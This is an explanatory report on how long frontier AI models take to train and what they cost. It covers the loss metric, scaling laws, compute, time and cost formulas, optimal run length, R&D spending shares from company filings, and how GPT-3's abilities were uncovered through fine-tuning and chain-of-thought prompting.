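# How long it takes and what it costs to train a frontier AI model, and what developers learn about it along the way

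## How a frontier model is trained, and how time and cost are calculated

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Nearly all the well-known ones are large language models, which are neural networks that take in text and produce more of it by doing arithmetic on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets those numbers, and it takes so much arithmetic that researchers often define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) counted a model as frontier if it ranked among the ten most compute-intensive when it was released.

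Developers train a frontier model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, which usually takes longer, the model learns to predict the next piece of text over a very large body of data. Fine-tuning, which many papers call post-training, is all the training after that. Pretraining a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips and weeks or months, and public estimates of the cost of one run range from tens of millions of dollars to about half a billion. Developers seldom publish what they spend, so outsiders estimate it with formulas short enough to do by hand.

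### From raw text to a released model

A developer starts by collecting text, mostly from the web, and discarding much of it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) describes an early example that is tiny by later standards. The team collected web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to, keeping only those whose links had earned at least three points from other users, a rough sign that somebody found the page worth reading. That left 20.3 million documents containing 16.2 billion words. A tokenizer, a program that cuts text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, turned the words into 22.9 billion tokens. A token is usually a word or part of a word, and is the unit a model processes and predicts. The team set aside 660 million of the tokens to test their models on text not used in training.

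Pretraining sets now run to trillions of tokens, and *Fast and Simplex* (2025), a paper on a new model design, describes the supply of high-quality tokens as an emerging bottleneck. Developers also use existing models to generate text, called synthetic data. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists synthetic data, experiments at various scales, and models that are never released among the things companies spend computing power on before a final run begins.

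In these experiments, a developer trains many small models to compare mixtures of data, designs and settings, because a mistake in the final training run (the one that produces the released model) would waste months. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, quotes Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas giving this reason on a podcast: "You want to be sure that you've algorithmically got the right thing".

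Pretraining then starts with the parameters set to random numbers. At each step, the model processes a batch of text and, at every position, assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then adjusts all the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In most of their runs, Kaplan and colleagues took 250,000 steps with batches of about half a million tokens. Along the way, engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, which they can test, train further, or go back to when hardware fails.

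Pretraining produces a base model. It continues text well, but it may respond to a question with more questions, because some web pages follow one question with another. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example requests paired with good answers, so that it learns to predict the answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts at a task, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The scores may come from a person, another model or, for mathematics and code, a program that checks the answer.

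Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives the model knowledge and fine-tuning lets it access that knowledge. On this view, much of fine-tuning is elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or light training to bring out an ability the model already has. Researchers disagree about how far this view holds for long reinforcement learning runs.

Throughout this process, developers test checkpoints on exam questions and programming tasks, and look for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. If the results are poor, they may fine-tune the model further. They then release the model through an app or a programming interface, or publish its parameters for anyone to download.

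### Loss, the number that developers watch

The loss, or log-perplexity, is measured continuously during pretraining. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss is better. Raschka explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token, the model starts from "I", and two checkpoints of the same model give the following probabilities (the numbers are invented).

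| Token that came next | Early checkpoint: probability | −ln(probability) | Later checkpoint: probability | −ln(probability) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | 0.10 | 2.303 | 0.20 | 1.609 |
| like | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| chocolate | 0.02 | 3.912 | 0.08 | 2.526 |
| Average, which is the loss | | 2.303 | | 1.609 |

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of 2.303, and at one in five its loss would be 1.609. So a fall of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) means that the typical probability the model gives the correct token has doubled. Rare mistakes can add a lot to the loss. At the early checkpoint, for example, "chocolate" alone accounts for more than half of the total.

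The loss depends on both the text and the tokenizer, so two developers' losses can't be compared directly. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces gives the model fewer but harder predictions to make. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) avoids this tokenizer problem by measuring loss per byte of text instead of per token.

Loss matters so much because it is predictable. A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to small runs and then extend to a larger one. A common form, which *Fast and Simplex* takes over from work by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, is

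L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that come from the fit. The term with N shrinks as the model grows and the term with D shrinks as the data grow. E stays. It stands for the unpredictability of text itself, since no reader, however good, could always guess the next word, and so the loss cannot fall to zero.

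Kaplan and colleagues estimated from fitted curves that doubling a model's parameters cut the loss by only about 5%, provided there was enough data. The trend held for models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They also found that they could roughly predict the loss of a longer run from the early part of a single run's training curve.

A curve that fits small training runs well can still mislead. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended putting most of any extra compute into bigger models. By its exponents, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times larger on only about 1.9 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model and data should grow in proportion, which makes each about 3.2 times larger. Both groups got smooth curves from small runs, but a developer with a hundred million dollars to spend would have built quite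 different models depending on whose advice it followed.

Raschka points out that loss measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks. He still finds it striking how well the losses OpenAI published for its base models in 2026 follow the models' perceived performance.

### Compute, time and price

The formulas also use the FLOP, which is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train a model.

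compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Kaplan and colleagues derived the 6 by counting operations. To process one token, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, or two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes a backward pass through the network, which uses about twice as many operations, or four more per parameter. The count leaves out some operations that depend on the length of the text, but these were a small share of the total for the models they studied.

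Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, gives two adjustments that are often needed. If the model goes through its data more than once, each pass counts. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, only the active parameters count. A model with three trillion parameters that uses one trillion for any given token takes about as much computation to train, per token, as an ordinary model with one trillion.

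time = compute ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Chips spend much of a run waiting for data from memory or from each other, and large runs typically achieve 30 to 50% utilization, according to Epoch AI.

cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour.

Suppose a hypothetical developer trains a model with one trillion active parameters on about 16.7 trillion tokens, which takes about 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the first model to pass that total was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025. The hypothetical developer has 50,000 chips and runs them at 40% utilization. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, close to that of Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for such work in 2024 and 2025.

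| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Working speed of the cluster | 50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 | 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second |
| Time | 10^26 ÷ (2 × 10^19) | 5 million seconds, about 58 days |
| Chip-hours | 50,000 × 1,389 hours | about 69 million |
| Cost at $2 per chip-hour | 69.4 million × $2 | about $139 million |

Epoch AI treats $2 an hour as the general industry rate for an H100. Doubling the number of chips would halve the training time without changing the cost, if utilization stayed the same. Raising utilization from 30% to 50% would shorten the run from 77 days to 46 and cut its cost from $185 million to $111 million. Denain and Wu allow for prices between $1.50 and $3 an hour. Across both ranges, the same run could cost anywhere from about $83 million to $278 million, and quoted training costs are rarely more precise than that.

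Reinforcement learning costs more per operation because the model spends much of that stage generating its attempts token by token, which uses the chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume a utilization of 5 to 20% for this stage in their main text and 1 to 10% in their appendix. At 10% utilization, a given number of FLOP takes four times as many chip-hours as at 40%. A fine-tuning stage can therefore account for a much larger share of training time and cost than of FLOP.

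Outsiders estimate training compute with whichever formula they have the numbers for. Meta published the size of Llama 3.1 405B and the amount of data it was trained on, so Epoch AI could multiply them and call the result precise. For OpenAI's GPT-4, Epoch AI had to use second-hand reports of the chips and the duration of training. Its methods page gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, meaning the true value could be higher or lower by a factor of about 31.

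### Three ways of counting the cost

The $139 million figure assumes that the developer rents chips by the hour, at a price that includes electricity, servers and networking. Many developers instead own their chips or have private terms with a cloud company. Cottier and colleagues compare rental prices with two other methods.

One of these charges the run for the value that the hardware loses while it works, plus the energy. Chips lose value mainly because better ones appear. The paper sets the loss at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which leaves a chip worth about 72% of its price after twelve months. For a run much shorter than a year this comes to roughly

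hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is 0.14 times the natural logarithm of 10.

Suppose each chip in the invented run is new and cost $40,000, including its share of the servers and network. Buying all 50,000 chips would have cost $2 billion, but the hardware cost for the run is about $102 million. The energy estimate uses Epoch AI's assumptions for xAI's later model Grok 4. Each chip's 700 watts is multiplied by 2.03 to include the rest of the equipment and by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and the average draw is three quarters of the peak. That gives 1.28 kilowatts per chip and 89 gigawatt-hours for the run, or about $9 million at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. The total is $111 million, compared with $139 million for renting.

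The purchase price of the hardware determines who can train a frontier model. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware behind GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, while the final training run used up $40 million of hardware value and energy. Across the models they studied, cost estimates based on rental prices were on average about twice as high as those based on depreciation. They preferred depreciation where the data allowed it.

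Their remaining method estimates the full cost of developing a model, including experiments, failed attempts, fine-tuning and staff. They multiplied the compute of the final run by between 1.2 and 4, a range based on public information about a few older models. (Denain and Wu found that final runs take only a minority of research compute, which suggests that this range was low for later companies.) For staff costs, they counted the people credited on each model's paper, guessed the share of their time spent on the model (a median of a fifth for most models), and used a median total pay of $330,000 a year.

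They did this for four models from 2020 to 2023: GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra, and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3. Staff made up 29–49% of the total cost, hardware 47–64%, and energy 2–6%. Excluding company shares from pay reduced the staff share to between a fifth and a third. Gemini Ultra, whose paper credits 941 people, had the highest staff share, though the researchers thought this figure might be too high. Hardware for the whole development of GPT-4 cost $90 million, more than twice the cost of its final training run. These totals exclude data-centre buildings and the purchase of data.

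### The most expensive run on record

From 2016 to 2023, the cost of final training runs, measured as hardware depreciation plus energy, grew by a factor of 2.4 a year. Cottier and colleagues estimated this rate from 41 models, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. When they used rental prices instead, the rate was 2.5. Extending the trend, they expected a run to cost a billion dollars by the start of 2027.

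Grok 4, from July 2025, has the highest cost in Epoch AI's table of training costs, at $500 million in 2023 dollars. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the run took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, with the rental and depreciation methods giving the same median. GPT-4 cost about a twelfth as much 28 months earlier, which means the cost roughly tripled each year.

The estimate for Grok 4 is rough because it starts from public statements by xAI that Epoch AI describes as often vague. Epoch AI puts the compute at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. By the formulas, doing that in 246 million H100-hours would require the chips to run at about 57% of their usual peak speed, which is above the range Epoch AI gives as typical. Part of the run may have used a faster, less precise number format, or one of the two figures may be somewhat off.

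A newer overview, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), reports that training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year and the compute of frontier language models fivefold. These rates are consistent, because the ratio between them is close to the yearly gain in chip performance per dollar (1.49-fold). But if costs had risen 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4 onwards, they would have passed two billion dollars by late 2026, and no run with a public price is near that. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the record training cost using Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 and finds that it is only about ten times the cost of GPT-4.

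Secrecy probably explains much of the difference. The database can rank only the runs whose cost outsiders can estimate, and the companies can afford larger ones. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, though that sum covers far more than training. Half a billion dollars is best read as the largest public estimate of what a run cost.

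Transformer reported that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any model before it, but that assessments did not place it markedly above smaller rivals. A developer can calculate the length and price of a run before it starts, and forecast the loss within some margin. During the run, the measured loss shows whether the forecast was right. It is much harder to predict from these numbers what the finished model can do and how it will behave. The models of 2020 to 2026 differ in how much of this their developers knew before the run, how much they learned during it, and how much they learned only afterwards.

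## Why training runs last months, and what is spent around them

The formulas for time and cost don't determine how long a run should take. The hypothetical run of 10^26 FLOP would take 58 days on 50,000 chips. At the same utilization and rental price, it would take about 19 months on 5,000 chips and under six days on 500,000. All three runs would cost $139 million, but developers avoid both the very long run and the very short one.

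Very short runs are hard for technical reasons. Each training step starts from the parameters the previous step produced, so the steps must run in order, and extra chips can only divide the work within a step. As more chips share that work, they spend more time exchanging results. Pretraining also mostly takes place in a single, closely connected cluster, so the size of a developer's largest cluster limits how fast pretraining can go. Grok 4's estimated 246 million chip-hours would take 100,000 chips 102 days.

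Very long runs are technically possible but waste money, for a reason that takes a little algebra.

### The longest run worth starting

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out how long a run should last if the developer wants as much computation as possible for its money by a fixed date. The developer buys its chips on the day the run starts, S, and uses them until the deadline, T. Chips keep improving, so the computation per year that a dollar buys grows exponentially:

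H(S) = H₀ × e^(g × S)

where H₀ is the starting value and g is the yearly rate of progress. Chips bought at time S work for T − S years, so by the deadline each dollar has bought

F = H₀ × e^(g × S) × (T − S)

Waiting gets the developer better chips but leaves less time to use them. Suppose g is 0.281, which means that computation per dollar doubles every 2.46 years and grows by about 2.4% a month. Five years before the deadline, waiting another month costs a sixtieth of the remaining time, or 1.7%, so the developer should wait. Two years before the deadline, a month's delay costs 4.2%, so the run should already have started. To find the balance, set the derivative of F with respect to S to zero:

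dF/dS = H₀ × e^(g × S) × [g × (T − S) − 1] = 0, so T − S = 1/g

The best length for a training run depends only on the rate of progress, g, and not on the size of the budget or the date of the deadline. When g is 0.281, the best length is about 3.55 years, far longer than any frontier run.

As chips improve, researchers also find training methods that reach the same result with less computation, and companies raise more money. Both are further reasons to wait, and in this simple model their growth rates add to g.

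| What grows while the developer waits | g per year | Best length of run |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 0.28 | 3.6 years |
| Chips and training methods | 0.82 | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budget | 1.31 | 9.1 months |
| Chips, training methods and budget | 1.85 | 6.5 months |

The estimate of how fast training methods improve came from image recognition, where the compute needed for a given result had fallen 44-fold in seven years. Sevilla and colleagues suspected that some methods were improving faster, which would make the best length for a training run even shorter.

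The two rows with a growing budget assume that money arriving after the start is useless. This is doubtful, because a company can pause a run, save a checkpoint and continue with more and newer chips. It then has no reason to wait for money, and if training methods don't improve, the best length returns to 3.6 years. Improving methods still favour a late start, because the team largely settles on its recipe before the run begins. In May 2026 the researchers added a case with all three kinds of growth, in which the developer adds chips during the run but keeps its original recipe, and found a best length of 10.2 months.

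A later estimate by Epoch AI leaves budgets out, on the grounds that developers can add new chips during a run. It uses newer rates of progress, 1.35-fold a year for chips and threefold for algorithms:

g = ln(1.35) + ln(3) = 0.300 + 1.099 = 1.399

The best length for a training run is then 1/1.399 of a year, or 8.6 months. The 90% confidence interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months. It is wide mostly because the rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain, and Epoch AI puts that rate between twofold and sixfold a year.

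A training run can be a few months shorter or longer than the optimal 8.6 months and lose little efficiency. According to the formula for F, with these rates, six-month and twelve-month runs each get about 94% as much useful computation per dollar as an 8.6-month run. A three-month run gets only 67%, but a developer may gladly accept that loss if it wants to release before a rival.

### Do developers actually choose this way?

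Delaying a three-month run by a few weeks probably wouldn't get a developer better chips, because new generations arrive a year or two apart. A company that buys chips can also use them afterwards for its next model or its customers, so it doesn't have to recover their cost from a single run, though the formula assumes it does.

Sevilla and colleagues expected smooth growth to be a good enough approximation of stepwise progress. They acknowledged that the model fits renters badly, because a developer that rents a small part of a cloud company's capacity should wait as long as it can and then train briefly on a very large number of chips. They didn't study that case in depth.

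Developers don't seem to have chosen the length of past runs by such a calculation either. They often trained on chips that were two or three years old. If they had been weighing longer runs against better hardware, the longer runs in any given year should have used less cost-effective chips, and mostly they didn't. Still, the longest known runs up to early 2023 lasted about six months, which is within most of the limits in the table.

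The argument is therefore more useful as an upper limit on the length of a run than as a description of what developers do. Most of what it leaves out would make runs shorter. A company unsure about next year's chips or budget has good reason not to tie up its money in one long project. Hardware also breaks. When Meta trained OPT on a cluster of 128 machines, the run could not go more than a day or two without a failure that somebody had to find and fix by hand. A developer that releases a model late also loses attention and customers.

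### Runs are getting longer

Epoch AI also measured how long frontier runs have taken. It looked at language models released after 2020 that were among the five largest by training compute at release, and included the 38 with an estimated training time. Run length grew by a factor of about 1.4 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. If that continues, runs will reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, though the interval for that date is August 2025 to September 2029.

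Projected back from May 2027, the trend implies a typical length of about seven months in late 2026. This is hard to check because developers disclose little. In its 2026 share prospectus, Anthropic tells investors only that a run may span weeks or months and cost many millions of dollars, as Financial Express reported in *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The sample may also be skewed, since it excludes models whose developers don't disclose the training time.

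The time between two releases is also a poor guide to training time, because people outside the company can't tell a delayed start from a longer run. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed it had put off training a powerful new model because of security concerns.

If runs stop getting longer, total training compute will probably grow more slowly. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in compute since 2018 to longer training. Developers could compensate by building clusters faster or by spreading a single run over several clusters, but either way they would have to pay for more chips at once.

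### Most research computing happens outside the final run

Denain and Wu estimated what share of research compute spending went to final training runs at OpenAI and at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The two Chinese companies had to publish their spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The dollar amounts in the last column are calculated from the other two columns.

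| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

So for every dollar that OpenAI put into the final runs of its released models, it spent more than nine on other research computing.

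For the Chinese companies, the total comes from the share documents, but the cost of the final runs is an estimate. Denain and Wu took the training compute of each released model, including its fine-tuning, and converted it into dollars with the usual formula. They assumed that spending came three months before release, so they matched MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with the models it released in 2025. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilization and price, using the same two values for all the models each time, because a market-wide error in the price of chips would affect every model's cost in the same direction.

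MiniMax's share depends heavily on one product, its video generator Hailuo 02, which cost between $5 million and $51 million to train, with a median estimate of $18 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the share to about 12%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is too low, because the total still includes any money MiniMax spent on Hailuo research. Z.ai's share may be too high, because its published total covers only the computing it bought from other companies, not its own hardware.

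These are all shares of spending. Experiments use chips less efficiently than a final run does, because they involve more waiting, debugging and failed jobs. The final run therefore probably accounts for a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

Denain and Wu considered whether companies behind the frontier can skip some of the experiments. A follower can read published papers, train on the output of a leading model, or know that something is possible because a rival has done it, which should let it put more of its budget into final runs. MiniMax's spending fits this idea and Z.ai's doesn't, and estimates for only three companies, with wide margins of error, can't settle the question. If the idea is right, the price of a final run is a rough guide to the cost of copying a known method, but a much weaker guide to the cost of finding one.

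### What Anthropic's accounts add

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering, which contains the most detailed accounts any frontier developer had released until then. The company spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, three times as much as in 2024, according to *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (The Korea Times, 2026). It spent $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026 alone.

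Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), used the accounts to estimate where the money went.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
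| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Serving customers took at most 27% of the total in 2026, down from 44% a year earlier, while training, research and internal use, including staff use of Claude, took at least 66%. Anthropic doesn't report final training runs separately from the rest of that second category. If they took between 9.6% and 22.6% of it, the range that Denain and Wu found elsewhere, they cost roughly $0.6 billion to $1.3 billion in six months. That sum makes a run costing as much as Grok 4's estimated half a billion dollars look affordable, but it would cover all the models trained in the period, so it doesn't show that any single run cost more than Grok 4's.

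Training also competes with serving customers for the same chips. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and says that customers want more than it can supply. In the first half of 2026, it took in almost seven dollars of revenue for each dollar it spent on serving customers. If extra capacity had earned as much, which is far from certain, the chips for a $139 million training run could have brought in more than $900 million from customers over the same period. A developer with more demand than it can meet therefore has a strong reason to keep runs short and an even stronger reason to avoid repeating them.

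Anthropic buys much of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so it has to decide roughly how large its clusters will be before it knows what it will train on them. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the best training recipe when the chips arrive may need only a third to a fifth as much compute as the best one did when the company ordered them. Many of its contracts also require payment whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying "then you go bankrupt" of a scenario in which demand grew fivefold a year instead of the tenfold he had planned for.

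Ordering too little is also expensive. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, about half of its total compute bill. The company told investors that such capacity "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year contracts, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). The price of a chip-hour, and so of a training run, depends partly on when the developer signed the contract.

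By 10 November, Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Observer reported in *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) that $70.7 billion of this falls due in the year to September 2027 and that much of the rest extends through 2045. The money will pay for serving customers as well as training.

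### The cost of data

More compute is of limited use without more text. If model and data should grow in proportion, as Hoffmann and colleagues concluded, then when compute grows fivefold a year, training data must grow about 2.2-fold, and people don't write good new text nearly that fast. The hypothetical run used 16.7 trillion tokens, so its successor a year later would need about 37 trillion, and the next one about 84 trillion.

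Developers can reuse text or generate synthetic data, but both take more compute. Denain and Wu count generating synthetic data as research computing, so their totals for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai already include part of the cost of data.

Using text that belongs to other people can also lead to legal costs. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to settle a lawsuit by authors over its use of their books. *Anthropic Files Confidential IPO Prospectus, Targeting a Trillion‑Dollar Valuation* (besthub.dev) gives the sum as $1.5 billion. That is three times the highest public estimate for a training run, and about a fifth of what Anthropic spent on compute in 2025. A court settlement isn't a market price, so it isn't a sound basis for calculating a cost per token. Estimates of training cost that count only chips, energy and staff leave out such settlements.

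### Learning from runs that are cheap enough to repeat

A final run takes months, uses chips that could otherwise serve paying customers, and may still fail. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that "there is no guarantee that any given training run will succeed", according to Financial Express. Developers therefore learn mostly from smaller models.

An experiment with a thousandth of the hypothetical run's compute would train a model with about 32 billion parameters on about 530 billion tokens, if model and data shrink in proportion. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost $139,000 and take under six days on 512 chips. Small experiments don't need the big cluster, so those chips can be anywhere. The developer could run a thousand such experiments for the price of the final run. If it divided its money as OpenAI did in 2024, it would have about $1.3 billion for research computing besides the final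 run. That would cover more than nine thousand of these experiments, although much of the money would go to generating data and running larger trials.

With experiments this cheap, a team can change one thing at a time. It can train two models that differ only in their mixture of data, then train both again from different random starting numbers to see whether the difference was luck. It can repeat the comparison with larger models to check whether the same mixture still does better. The final run combines all the choices from these experiments, and the team does it once. If the finished model is unexpectedly bad at something, the team can't tell from that run alone which choice was responsible, or whether another random start would have avoided the problem.

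The developer also continues experimenting during the final run. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, by the end of an 8.6-month run the developer would know how to get the same result with less than half the compute. It can use some of what it has learned when it fine-tunes the model, but the rest has to wait for the next model.

Small models are informative only about tasks they can already do to some degree. Loss works well as a measure because even a tiny model has one, and it falls smoothly as models grow. But if every model in the experiments scores zero on a hard programming task, the team can't tell which of two designs is better for that task or predict how a larger model will score. Its first useful measurement may come from a checkpoint of the final run, after it has spent most of the money.

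## GPT-3 (2020–2022): abilities found long after training

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020, and two years later researchers were still finding out what it could do. Before training, the company had a good forecast of the model's loss and a reasonable guess about its best-known ability. But in its published tests, OpenAI never prompted the model to write out its working, which researchers later found made a large difference in arithmetic.

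*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a model with 175 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Six times the product of those numbers is 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP, which almost exactly matches OpenAI's own figure of 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a whole day). The hypothetical cluster of 50,000 modern chips would do this training in about four and a half hours, for roughly $440,000.

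The team followed the advice of Kaplan and colleagues to train a very large model on relatively little text. GPT-3 got 1.7 tokens per parameter, about a tenth of the hypothetical model's ratio. The researchers also trained seven smaller models, the smallest with 125 million parameters, on the same number of tokens. The loss kept falling along the expected curve, with at most a slight departure, for another hundredfold increase in compute.

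The GPT-3 team tried to remove the questions in its planned tests from the training text, but a bug left some of them in. By the time the team discovered the mistake, training the model again would have cost too much. The team instead estimated how much the leaked questions had inflated each score, and marked or withheld the doubtful results.

### What OpenAI reported in 2020

The main finding was that GPT-3 could pick up a task from examples in its prompt. A user writes a few solved cases followed by an unsolved one, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters. GPT-3 could process 2,048 tokens at once, which left room for 10 to 100 examples of most tasks.

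OpenAI had been looking for the ability to learn from examples. GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, had shown a weak form of it, and loss improved smoothly as models grew, so Brown and colleagues thought it plausible that this ability would improve too. The accuracies below, in percent, are for the largest model.

| Task | No examples | One example | Several examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
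| Questions on finer details (Natural Questions) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
| Removing stray characters from a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Supplying the last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |

GPT-3 could remove stray characters from a word two times out of three when the prompt included examples, but a tester who gave none would have concluded that it could hardly ever do so. The last row shows that experiments on small models can mislead. The gain there came from presenting each passage as a fill-in-the-blank exercise, with several solved exercises before it. The same format lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20%, so a team that chose its prompts by testing them on that model would have rejected the best one.

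Arithmetic improved abruptly with model size. The 13-billion-parameter model got two-digit addition and subtraction right about half the time, and every other kind of problem less than 10% of the time. GPT-3 got 100% on two-digit addition and 80.2% on three-digit addition. To check whether it had memorized the answers, the researchers searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit addition problems and found only 17.

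Some failures were harder to interpret. In one test, the model had to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than chance. The researchers rephrased the task several ways without success. That could mean the model lacked the ability, or that nobody had yet found the right prompt.

### Fine-tuning with human ratings

GPT-3 was a base model, and it didn't always continue a text the way a user wanted. When given the first sentence of a news article, it often wrote replies, as if the sentence were a tweet. Putting three complete articles in the prompt solved this, but few customers would want to do that for every request.

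In March 2022, OpenAI published a more convenient solution called InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned in three steps (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). The team first trained GPT-3 on good answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked four to nine model answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a separate model to predict those rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts to make answers with high predicted ratings more likely. It mixed some pretraining text into this last step because scores on several public tests otherwise fell.

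Training the largest InstructGPT this way took 60 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. At the hypothetical developer's prices, that compute would cost about $7,000, or $29,000 if the chips ran at 10% utilization instead of 40%. These figures exclude the contractors' pay and the experiments.

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when the researchers gave GPT-3 a carefully chosen prompt with examples. Raters even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, although pretraining the smaller model had taken less than 1% as much compute.

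This doesn't mean that the small model knew more, because more than half of the prompts asked for things like stories and brainstorming, where following the request matters more than hard reasoning or rare facts. Ouyang and colleagues also noticed that GPT-3 could already do some of what looked new. It answered about half the time when asked what a list in a short program was for, but in the example they printed, it wrote four options for a multiple-choice quiz instead. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from eliciting abilities GPT-3 already had, though the team didn't measure how much.

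### Asking for the steps

Other researchers got large gains without any further training. In January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues published *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put examples in the prompt, as Brown and colleagues had, but wrote out the reasoning that led to each answer. Eight such examples were enough for Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model to set a record on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. PaLM beat a version of GPT-3 that other researchers had fine-tuned for math and paired with a second model to check its answers.

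Four months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, then gave the model's response back to it and asked for the final number. On MultiArith, a set of 600 word problems that take several steps, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. This was probably because the model could use each intermediate result it wrote down in the next step, instead of having to do the whole calculation before its first token.

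The exact wording mattered. "Let's think" alone got the model to 57.5%, and "Don't think. Just feel." got it to 18.8%. The researchers tried 16 phrases on the same problems and reported the best, which inflates the result a little, but that choice can't explain a gain of 61 points. They also found sound reasoning in 94% of the 50 correct answers they inspected.

The 78.7% is the score of text-davinci-002, a later model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions, so it doesn't show that GPT-3 had been able to solve four out of five of these problems, unnoticed, since 2020. The later model's training data ran to June 2021, a year after OpenAI described GPT-3, and OpenAI hadn't published the model's size. Kojima and colleagues also tested the original GPT-3 and an earlier fine-tuned model, text-davinci-001. The table gives the percentage of MultiArith problems each model solved.

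| Prompt | Original GPT-3 | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 3.3 | 8.0 | 17.7 |
| Eight examples, answers only | 8.1 | 14.0 | 33.7 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 19.0 | 47.8 | 78.7 |
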